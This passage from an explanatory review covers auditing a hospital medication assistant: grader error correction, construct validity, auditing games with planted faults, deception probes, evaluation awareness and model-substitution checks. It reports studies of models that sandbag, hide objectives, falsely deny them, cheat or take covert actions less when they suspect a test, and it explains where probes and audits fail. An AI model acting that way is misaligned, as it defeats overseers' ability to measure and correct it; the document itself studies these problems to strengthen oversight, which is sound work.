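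A scorer can also miss forbidden actions by checking only what an agent writes. In data from a test called GAP, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 cases in which an agent's written reply was safe. The agent had still made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them, about 21%. An evaluator of the medication assistant therefore has to read the order records as well as the assistant's written replies.

Token budgets, which limit how much an agent can write before the test stops it, can have a similar effect. In another set of archived runs, where agents worked in teams, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. A 50,000-token budget would have cut off more than half of the failures. An evaluator who then excluded unfinished runs would have reported a much better result.

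*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output also changes depending on whether the model can search the web and whether it is reached through the programming interface that evaluators use or the ordinary user interface. The hospital's auditor should therefore test through the screens that nurses use.

### When another model grades the answers

An automated grader's false alarms hurt the developer and can also obscure real failures. Suppose a grader catches every real failure but also flags 1% of good sessions. In 10,000 sessions, an assistant exactly at the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 fails about 10 times. The grader flags those failures and about 100 good sessions. Counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 11 in 1,000. A perfect assistant would get about 100 flags, and one at twice the limit about 120. Chance alone typically moves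 such counts by about ten, so the number of flags barely distinguishes the three assistants.

Many graders have error rates much higher than 1%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a grader with a human annotator on 855 pairs of answers, about half of them from a medical-practice dataset. When the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, the grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers (4.5%) and missed 4 of 83 unsafe ones. When the assistant had such memory, the grader wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe answers (17%) and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones.

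*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, reports that its grader flagged 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe. In all 43, the model had refused a harmful request and then added something harmless, such as why the request was dangerous. A grader could make the same mistake with an assistant that declines to order a dangerous dose and explains why.

According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on models' safeguards. The graders did only slightly better than chance on average, and they overestimated how often the attacks succeeded.

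An evaluator can correct for the grader's errors if people check a sample of its verdicts. Let f be the share of sessions the grader flags, a its false alarm rate and s the share of real failures it catches. The true failure rate is then (f − a)/(s − a), a formula Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the example above, it gives (0.01099 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 1 in 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in a and s.

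At low failure rates, that uncertainty is the main problem. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 good sessions and finds that the grader flagged 10 of them. The 95% interval for a, the rate at which the grader flags good sessions, then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 6 in 1,000. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-checked answers narrow the interval to a width of ten percentage points. That may be enough to compare two chatbots, but the width is a hundred times the hospital's limit.

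*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. It converts the limit on real failures into a limit on flags, here 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 1.099%, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. A perfect assistant has a flag rate of 1%, only 0.099 percentage points below the limit before the margin is subtracted. By the paper's formula, the pharmacist would have to check about 27,000 good sessions to give a perfect assistant even odds of passing, however many sessions the grader reads. If the pharmacist ignored the grader and read 2,995 sessions, that assistant would pass every time. The method is better suited to looser limits, such as the 25% used in one of the paper's main comparisons. The hospital would do better to have the pharmacist review every flagged session, as suggested earlier. With 110 flags this takes about 18 hours, and the auditor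 then has to estimate only how many failures the grader missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that checking a grader once and reusing its error rates for later models assumes those rates stay the same from model to model. If they change, the corrected failure rate can be wrong, as the figures for assistants with and without memory show. The grader flagged 287 of the 855 answers given with memory. Correcting that number with the error rates measured without memory gives a failure rate of 32%, but the human annotator found 21%.

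Adding a second grader is a weak safeguard if both make the same mistakes. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models which rules a fixed procedure could check and which needed judgement. The rules came from sources such as the EU AI Act, US financial guidance and the rulebook of a working AI agent. Across groups of rules, agreement with a reference grader rose from 30% to 77%, while the share of rules that a fixed procedure could actually check stayed the same. On the agent's own rules, when all four models agreed that a fixed check would do, they were wrong about one time in six. These figures are approximate because most of the answers the study treated as correct also came from a language model. Fixed checks are still worth using where they clearly apply. For example, a few lines of code can check the order record to see whether the assistant cancelled a drug, but deciding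 whether its account left out something important takes judgement.

### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445. Only 16% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where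 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, typically without a confidence interval.

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. They used the weighted combination that best separates the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on safety tests. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, which was higher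 than the average correlation of about 0.68 between one capability test and another. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A high correlation doesn't make the score false, since a more capable medication assistant may well make fewer mistakes. But the hospital couldn't tell from the score whether the maker had done anything specific about disobedience or misreporting.

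Later work suggests that safety tests have problems beyond unintentionally measuring capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order. Capability tests generally did, but correlations between safety tests that shared the label "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" were often close to zero or negative. Tests graded by a model tended to agree with one another, and in one analysis, sharing this grading method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did.

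A low score on BBQ, the bias test mentioned above, can reflect poor reasoning rather than bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result developers report for new models. They also warn that weak correlations between tests don't prove that the tests are badly made, because a property such as bias may have several distinct parts.

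Tests of agents have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of agents' sessions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

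Another of the tests, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but it was one of the weakest on a science test and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Wang and colleagues also show how small samples can mislead. Among seven models, there seemed to be a strong trade-off between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising safe records (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

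*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects these findings with research on how training goes wrong. Test scores and training rewards both stand in for properties that are harder to measure, so developers can optimise a score or reward without improving the property itself. The survey uses this idea to organise the evidence and doesn't claim that all the failures have one cause. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour and openness separately instead of merging them into a single safety score. The hospital could also test validity directly by having pharmacists count failures in supervised real sessions and comparing the result with the maker's.

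### Test questions in the training data

Training data taken from the internet can include published test questions and their answers, so a model may do well on a test from memory but fail on a new case of the same kind. Reusing old test material increases this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The main defence Ulurmak and Kurban describe is to protect, update or redesign the test questions.

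An auditor can look for leakage by writing new scenarios as difficult as the public ones. Suppose the medication assistant fails none of 3,000 public scenarios and nine of 3,000 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, the chance of all nine failures falling in the new set would be 1 in 512. This would be good evidence that the public score is too favourable, but the auditor could only tell from the developer's training records whether the public scenarios had leaked or the new ones were harder.

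### What a published replication would catch

If the maker publishes its scenarios, settings and scoring code, an outside laboratory with access to the same build can measure how much the score varies between runs and between reasonable setups. The laboratory can also check, without running a model, whether the scoring formula rewards always answering "unsafe". If the maker also publishes the full sessions, people can reread them and measure the grader's errors. Finding out whether a score mainly reflects general ability requires results from many models, which no single maker's report would contain.

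An outside laboratory that repeats a public test can't tell whether the test questions leaked into the model's training data. Detecting that requires private questions or the developer's training records. Repeating the test also doesn't reveal runs that the developer left out. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Even when teams are honest, the treatment of missing answers can noticeably change the gap between their scores. Two coding agents built on the same model differed by 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded.

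*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the more serious the consequences of a claim, the harder its evidence is to reproduce. According to the paper, this problem mainly affects claims that a model is safe enough, rather than claims about a benchmark score.

An auditor who can see the developer's logs can at least calculate how much the missing runs might change the result. Wang and colleagues did this by counting every unusable output first as safe and then as a failure, for a test in which some models gave usable output in as few as 39% of cases. If 60 of the medication assistant's 3,055 sessions crashed and the rest had no failures, the failure rate in the test could be anywhere from zero to 2%, and 2% is twenty times the hospital's limit. The auditor would have to read those 60 sessions before accepting the claim. The test plan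 filed beforehand shows how many sessions the log should contain.

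## Experiments in which auditors search for planted faults

An outside laboratory can repeat a claim's count of failures, but a fault nobody has thought to count is harder to find. For example, the medication assistant might tend to recommend one manufacturer's drug when two would work equally well, and deny this when asked. If an auditor searches for hidden faults and reports none, either the model is sound or the auditor missed something, and in ordinary work nobody finds out which.

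In experiments called auditing games, researchers plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors can find it. A red team trains the model to have a fault that it won't readily reveal. A blue team, which doesn't know what the fault is or how the model was trained to have it, gets a fixed time to find it. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can measure the auditors' success rate, and also their false alarm rate if some of the models are sound.

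### What the auditor may examine

A blue team's chances of finding a planted fault depend partly on what it can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
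| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text) and the ability to train it further | Reading internal states, drawing out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, choosing better tests |

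Auditors can have outside-the-box access alongside any of the other kinds. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. A maker worried about theft could probably accept that.

They argue against relying on outputs alone because a model has far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and misses failures with unusual triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, shows how the actual system responds, and carries less risk than deeper access. Neither paper establishes how many more faults an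 auditor finds with more access, which the games can measure.

### What the blue teams found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Seth and Sankarapu add that the teams with tools for reading the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. This is weak evidence that deeper access helps, because if access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. The successful teams also seem to have had both the internal tools and the data, so we can't tell from this result which of the two helped.

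The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hides one looks safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not, but the red team had given two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives.

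In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't train the models. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three sound models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrote that it was confident the other was "the only model that should be deployed". One of the sound models was made by adding layers that did nothing to a copy of a small model, which the blue team already had as a trusted reference. The extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the team expected it to perform better and became suspicious when it didn't.

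In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct worked answer and checked whether its score jumped. A sandbagger already has the ability, so a single example can bring it out, while a sound model should gain little. This test raised the team's estimated probability of sandbagging from 25% to 96% for the sandbagger it had missed. But the estimate for the other sandbagger fell from 93% to 49%, and the team ran out of time to train that model on the one task where the model underperformed.

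| Phase | Sandbaggers caught | Sound models flagged | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would classify two or three correctly on average. With so few models, the rates are nearly meaningless, as Taylor and colleagues say. The 95% interval is about 1% to 99% for the share of sandbaggers caught and 29% to 100% for the first phase's false alarm rate.

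The planted oddities caused much of the blue team's failure in the real game, and any commercial product will have plenty of its own. In a practice game with simpler models and no planted oddities, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no sound models. Training didn't cleanly separate sandbaggers from sound models either, because one sound model gained ten percentage points on a set of science questions. It was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Later analysis found that training on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before measuring what they can do.

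Human teams are expensive, and they can't investigate the same model afresh once they know its fault. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which could investigate the same model repeatedly with different tools. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 faults, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret political loyalty. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

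With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. A second model wrote varied prompts, which the tool used to make the target continue a text, complete a partly written reply, or write the user's side of a conversation. "Black-box" therefore covers a wide range of access, since an auditor who could reach the assistant only through the nurses' screens couldn't do any of these things. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those trained most thoroughly against confession.

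Part of the problem was that the agent used good evidence poorly. It never used one of the simpler tools in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. In another case, the evidence clearly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent attributed this to flattery. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, which could change their ranking.

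How the researchers had trained the target model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor cannot know which group a commercial product resembles, and it may resemble neither. Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training can leave traces, or harder to find because a red team has deliberately hidden them.

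The benchmark also has a gap that the British game exposes. All 56 models have a planted fault, so the agent never has to conclude that a model is sound, and the results don't include a false alarm rate. Ten guesses per run would be much less impressive if the agent also reported ten faults in every sound model.

One of the 14 faults is particularly relevant to the hospital. The model gave only positive feedback to one company's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. An assistant that behaved differently for auditors' accounts would have the same type of fault.

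### Probes and their false alarms

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates something about its internal state, such as whether the model believes what it is saying. Researchers train it on labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. In the British game, probes flagged the sandbagging model that the blue team cleared, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result. Its caution was reasonable, because double negatives triggered the same kind of probe in a model that wasn't sandbagging.

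Probes have improved since then. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 examples and then questioned eight models with planted hidden goals. They asked some questions about a goal the model had and others about a goal it didn't have. The models gave the same denial to both, which was a lie in the first case and true in the second, so nobody could identify the lies from the text alone.

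Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, just over 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Probes need white-box access, but a method that needs only grey-box access did about as well on the typical model. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and to denying that it had lied.

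One of the eight steered one class of customer towards a particular supplier and behaved normally with everyone else. When the system's instructions said the user was in that class, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. For other users, it caught 2%, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with those users, the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal. An auditor who probed the medication assistant from a test account could find no sign of the fault, even if the model misbehaves on the wards.

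A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 19% at 1%. Seth and Sankarapu cite an earlier study in which probes with similar AUROCs caught at least 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. A regulator should therefore ask for the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, measured on material like the product's own.

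An auditor also cannot assume that a probe that works on one model or one kind of deception will work on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that matching probes to specific types of deception could improve the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe. *Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) mentions a study in which a well-known type of probe did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Since a probe reads one model's activations, the auditor would have to validate it again for each new build, and validation requires examples of that build lying, which the maker claims hardly exist.

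Planted faults are an imperfect check on probes. A model trained to have a hidden goal may not hold the belief it is supposedly lying about, a concern that Cooney and colleagues examine. If it doesn't hold that belief, a probe that detects no lie is correct. This may explain the score of 0.63 above, which was for a model meant to underperform in mathematics and deny it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

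### Models that recognise a test

Experiments with planted faults measure how well auditors search, but a model can undermine any search by behaving better whenever it recognises a test. If a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those, the tests will show a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. An assistant that fails at ten times the hospital's limit would then appear to be exactly at the limit.

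If the model recognises a share d of tests and behaves safely in them, a true failure rate p appears as p(1 − d), and a zero-failure test needs about 3/(p(1 − d)) sessions. For p = 0.1% and d = 90%, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean sessions instead of 2,995. Without a figure for d, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of p(1 − d) but not of p. The formula assumes that the model recognises risky and harmless tests equally often. If it mostly recognises the risky ones, even 30,000 sessions will be too few.

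*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large d might be. It measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and agent sessions. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions.

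How far test results understate a model's failure rate depends heavily on how readily the model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't show this, nor does it mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. If the model's scores for tests and for real sessions follow bell curves of equal width, it can recognise 90% of tests only by mistaking about a third of real sessions for tests. It would presumably behave well in those sessions too, which would lower its failure rate in real use, so the test results would understate that rate nearly sevenfold instead of tenfold. If it suspected a test in only 1% of real sessions, it would recognise about 28% of tests, and the measured rate would be only about a quarter too low.

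Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Recognising a test also matters only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour separately, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the model's belief about being tested but keep the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran such experiments in a 2025 project on training models not to scheme. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026)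 gives the results for OpenAI's o3. When the researchers deleted the passages of reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore hid a little less than half of o3's misbehaviour, a serious share but much smaller than the nine tenths in the example above.

This also complicates any claim that training has made a model safer. Developers usually compare misbehaviour before and after training, but training can also make a model more aware of tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning that it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Some of such a model's apparent improvement could come from recognising tests better.

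The effect can be stronger in newer models. peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a single environment built to tempt models, so the fivefold drop may not be typical. A model that believes nothing is real may instead behave worse in a test than in use.

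A model's written reasoning shows only some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that this awareness is significant and that the model doesn't always put it into words. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Apollo Research cites rates of 0.8% for spoken awareness and 6.5% for unspoken awareness, which was detected from the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a finding from the Mythos 5.2 card that, in 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings suggested that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because an auditor needs that estimate to correct a failure rate.

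Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and any tool the developer uses internally to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from a rule requiring this access. But producing the o3 figures did require the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

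Making tests more realistic is the easier remedy. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute checked whether models could tell its tests from real use, which it sampled by collecting its own staff's coding sessions with Claude. The paper warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. This is less of a problem for the hospital, because its assistant does ordinary ward work all day. The auditor could build tests from last year's sessions, mix them with unaltered sessions, and report both the assistant's failure rate and how well it tells the two kinds apart.

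### Whether tests can show that a hidden objective is absent

As described earlier, Seth and Sankarapu argue that observed behaviour can't prove a model has no hidden objective, because the model could conceal one perfectly. They want internal evidence for claims that a hidden objective is absent, and they propose a pilot scheme for collecting it.

Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on probable evidence rather than proof. Seth and Sankarapu argue against treating AI the same way, because engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products operate in. Language models don't yet have such limits.

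Let h be the auditor's initial probability that the model has a hidden objective, m the chance that a model with one passes the audit, and b the chance that a sound model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden objective after a pass is hm/(hm + (1 − h)b). The dispute is over whether m is smaller than b. If it is, a pass is evidence against a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu's perfect concealer has m = b, so a pass changes nothing. Planted faults are a way to measure m. The table uses h = 10%, and its two *AuditBench* rows rest on the generous assumption that sound models always pass.

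| Audit | Faulty model passes (m) | Sound model passes (b) | Probability of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect concealment | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 42% | 100% (assumed) | 4.5% |
| *AuditBench*, hardest models, average tool | 78% | 100% (assumed) | 8% |
| *Telling FIBS* probe, goal active | 6% | 98% | 0.7% |
| *Telling FIBS* probe, goal inactive | 98% | 98% | 10% |

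On these figures, the best black-box search roughly halves the auditor's suspicion, which is useful but unlikely to satisfy a regulator. The probe does far better if the auditor happens to question the model in the right context, but otherwise it doesn't help. In the first phase of the British game, all three sound models failed and one faulty model passed, so a pass was evidence of a fault.

The argument about perfect concealment is therefore correct but describes an extreme case. Its practical importance depends on how close real models come to that case, which the games can't show because their faults are artificial. This also limits the case for internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if trials showed that probes and similar methods separate aligned from misaligned models no better than well-designed behavioural tests. *AuditBench* suggests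 that this could be true, since its best tools were black-box, but the identical denials in *Telling FIBS* suggest otherwise.

They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could prove just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. The false alarms and the inactive goal described above support this objection. They propose requiring several independent kinds of internal evidence to agree. If even that agreement can't be reproduced, they would stop asking developers for claims that nobody can support.

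An auditor with permission to train the medication assistant could measure m and b on the product itself. A red team would plant faults in some copies and leave others alone, and the auditor would search all of them without knowing which were which. If the search found the fault in all 14 doctored copies, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the search finds at least 80% of faults like those. If it flagged none of 14 untouched copies, the auditor could say with the same confidence that its false alarm rate is below 20%, provided that the copies differed enough to count as separate tests. The maker's own product might still have a fault unlike any the red team thought of.

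## Proving that the model tested is the model in use

Even if the medication assistant passes every test described so far, the results apply only to the model, prompt, tools and safeguards that the auditor tested. The hospital reaches the assistant over a network and can't see whether any of these has changed. To save money, the maker, or the cloud company it rents from, could have switched to a smaller model or compressed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) by storing each with fewer digits. Other changes are routine, such as sending requests to a second model when the first is busy.

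Substituting another model in even a small share of sessions can make the safety claim false. Suppose the tested build fails in 0.5 of every 1,000 sessions and a cheaper model fails in 10. If the cheaper model handles a share q of sessions, the overall failure rate per 1,000 is 0.5(1 − q) + 10q, which exceeds the hospital's limit once q is above about 5%.

### Evidence of substitution

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies that host open models serve the weights the developer released. In summer 2024, they collected answers from 31 hosted versions of four Llama models at nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and compared them with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the 31 versions differed. The answers from one differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.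 The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a hidden watermark or a mistake in the settings, so the differences don't prove dishonesty. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect a model's output.

The problem is worse among unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers looked like those of a different model. At two services, for example, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4, a small open model.

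A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but one result matters to any buyer because it shows that a system can pass an identity test and still behave very differently from the one its developer offers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers, yet the identity test named the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. The resellers' versions also looked safer under one kind of attack, with a harmfulness score of about 0.67 instead of 0.90, so a safety test run through them would have understated the official model's risk.

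### What a comparison of outputs can detect

The test by Gao and colleagues has two systems continue the same 25 passages about ten times each. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first system's answers, plus the average within the second's, minus twice the average between the two. This should be close to zero for identical systems, and the auditor can find out how much it varies by chance by shuffling the answers between the systems. In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between similar Llama models only about three quarters of the time.

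Subtle or partial changes are harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed version, but they were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a knowledge test and its compressed version 77.8%. That 0.4-point difference is trivial for a knowledge test, but an equal rise in the assistant's failure rate would be more than three times the hospital's limit. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the similarity test also did no better than chance.

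Newer tests are very cheap. A language model asked to pick a random number tends to favour certain numbers, which differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used this to fingerprint models. They asked five such questions 50 times each and compared how often each answer appeared with stored frequencies from a trusted source. Across 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the average evidence clearly separated all 240 possible swaps of one model for another from honest service. For the four models for which they calculated costs, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents.

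The fingerprint can also change when only the model's prompt or settings change. That would suit a hospital that wants to know about any change, but the test doesn't detect these changes reliably enough. It flagged every major change to GPT-6 Sol's configuration, while some major changes to Claude Sonnet 5.5's never triggered it. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a match that the prompt is unchanged, or tell from a mismatch what changed.

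In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 2,500 questions were enough to estimate the share of substituted requests to within about two percentage points. With that many questions, the hospital's auditor could probably detect a supplier substituting another model in 5% of sessions, provided the supplier chose those sessions at random. But a supplier that recognised the auditor's questions because they were odd could send them to the right model and everything else to the cheap one.

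An auditor can detect more if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider and a trusted copy of the model use the same random seed, so they should choose nearly the same tokens. Comparing the tokens distinguishes a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Anyone can hold a trusted copy of an open model, but only the maker has the medication assistant's weights. The auditor should therefore record the assistant's fingerprint during the audit and repeat the same questions on the wards afterwards. At the usual 5% significance level, a weekly check would raise two or three false alarms a year, so the hospital should repeat a failed check before acting on it.

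### How an attestable audit works

Secure hardware offers stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its memory. The chip calculates a short code, called a hash, from the software loaded into the enclave. The hash changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the signed statement is called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the attestation also includes a fresh value supplied by the checker, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

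Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for developers who won't share their weights and auditors who won't share their questions. For the medication assistant, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
2. An enclave starts up from published software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement containing the key and the software's hash.
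3. The maker and the auditor each check this statement. The maker then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the questions and code.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, questions and code to that score, and posts the statement in a public log.
5. When the hospital uses the assistant, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.
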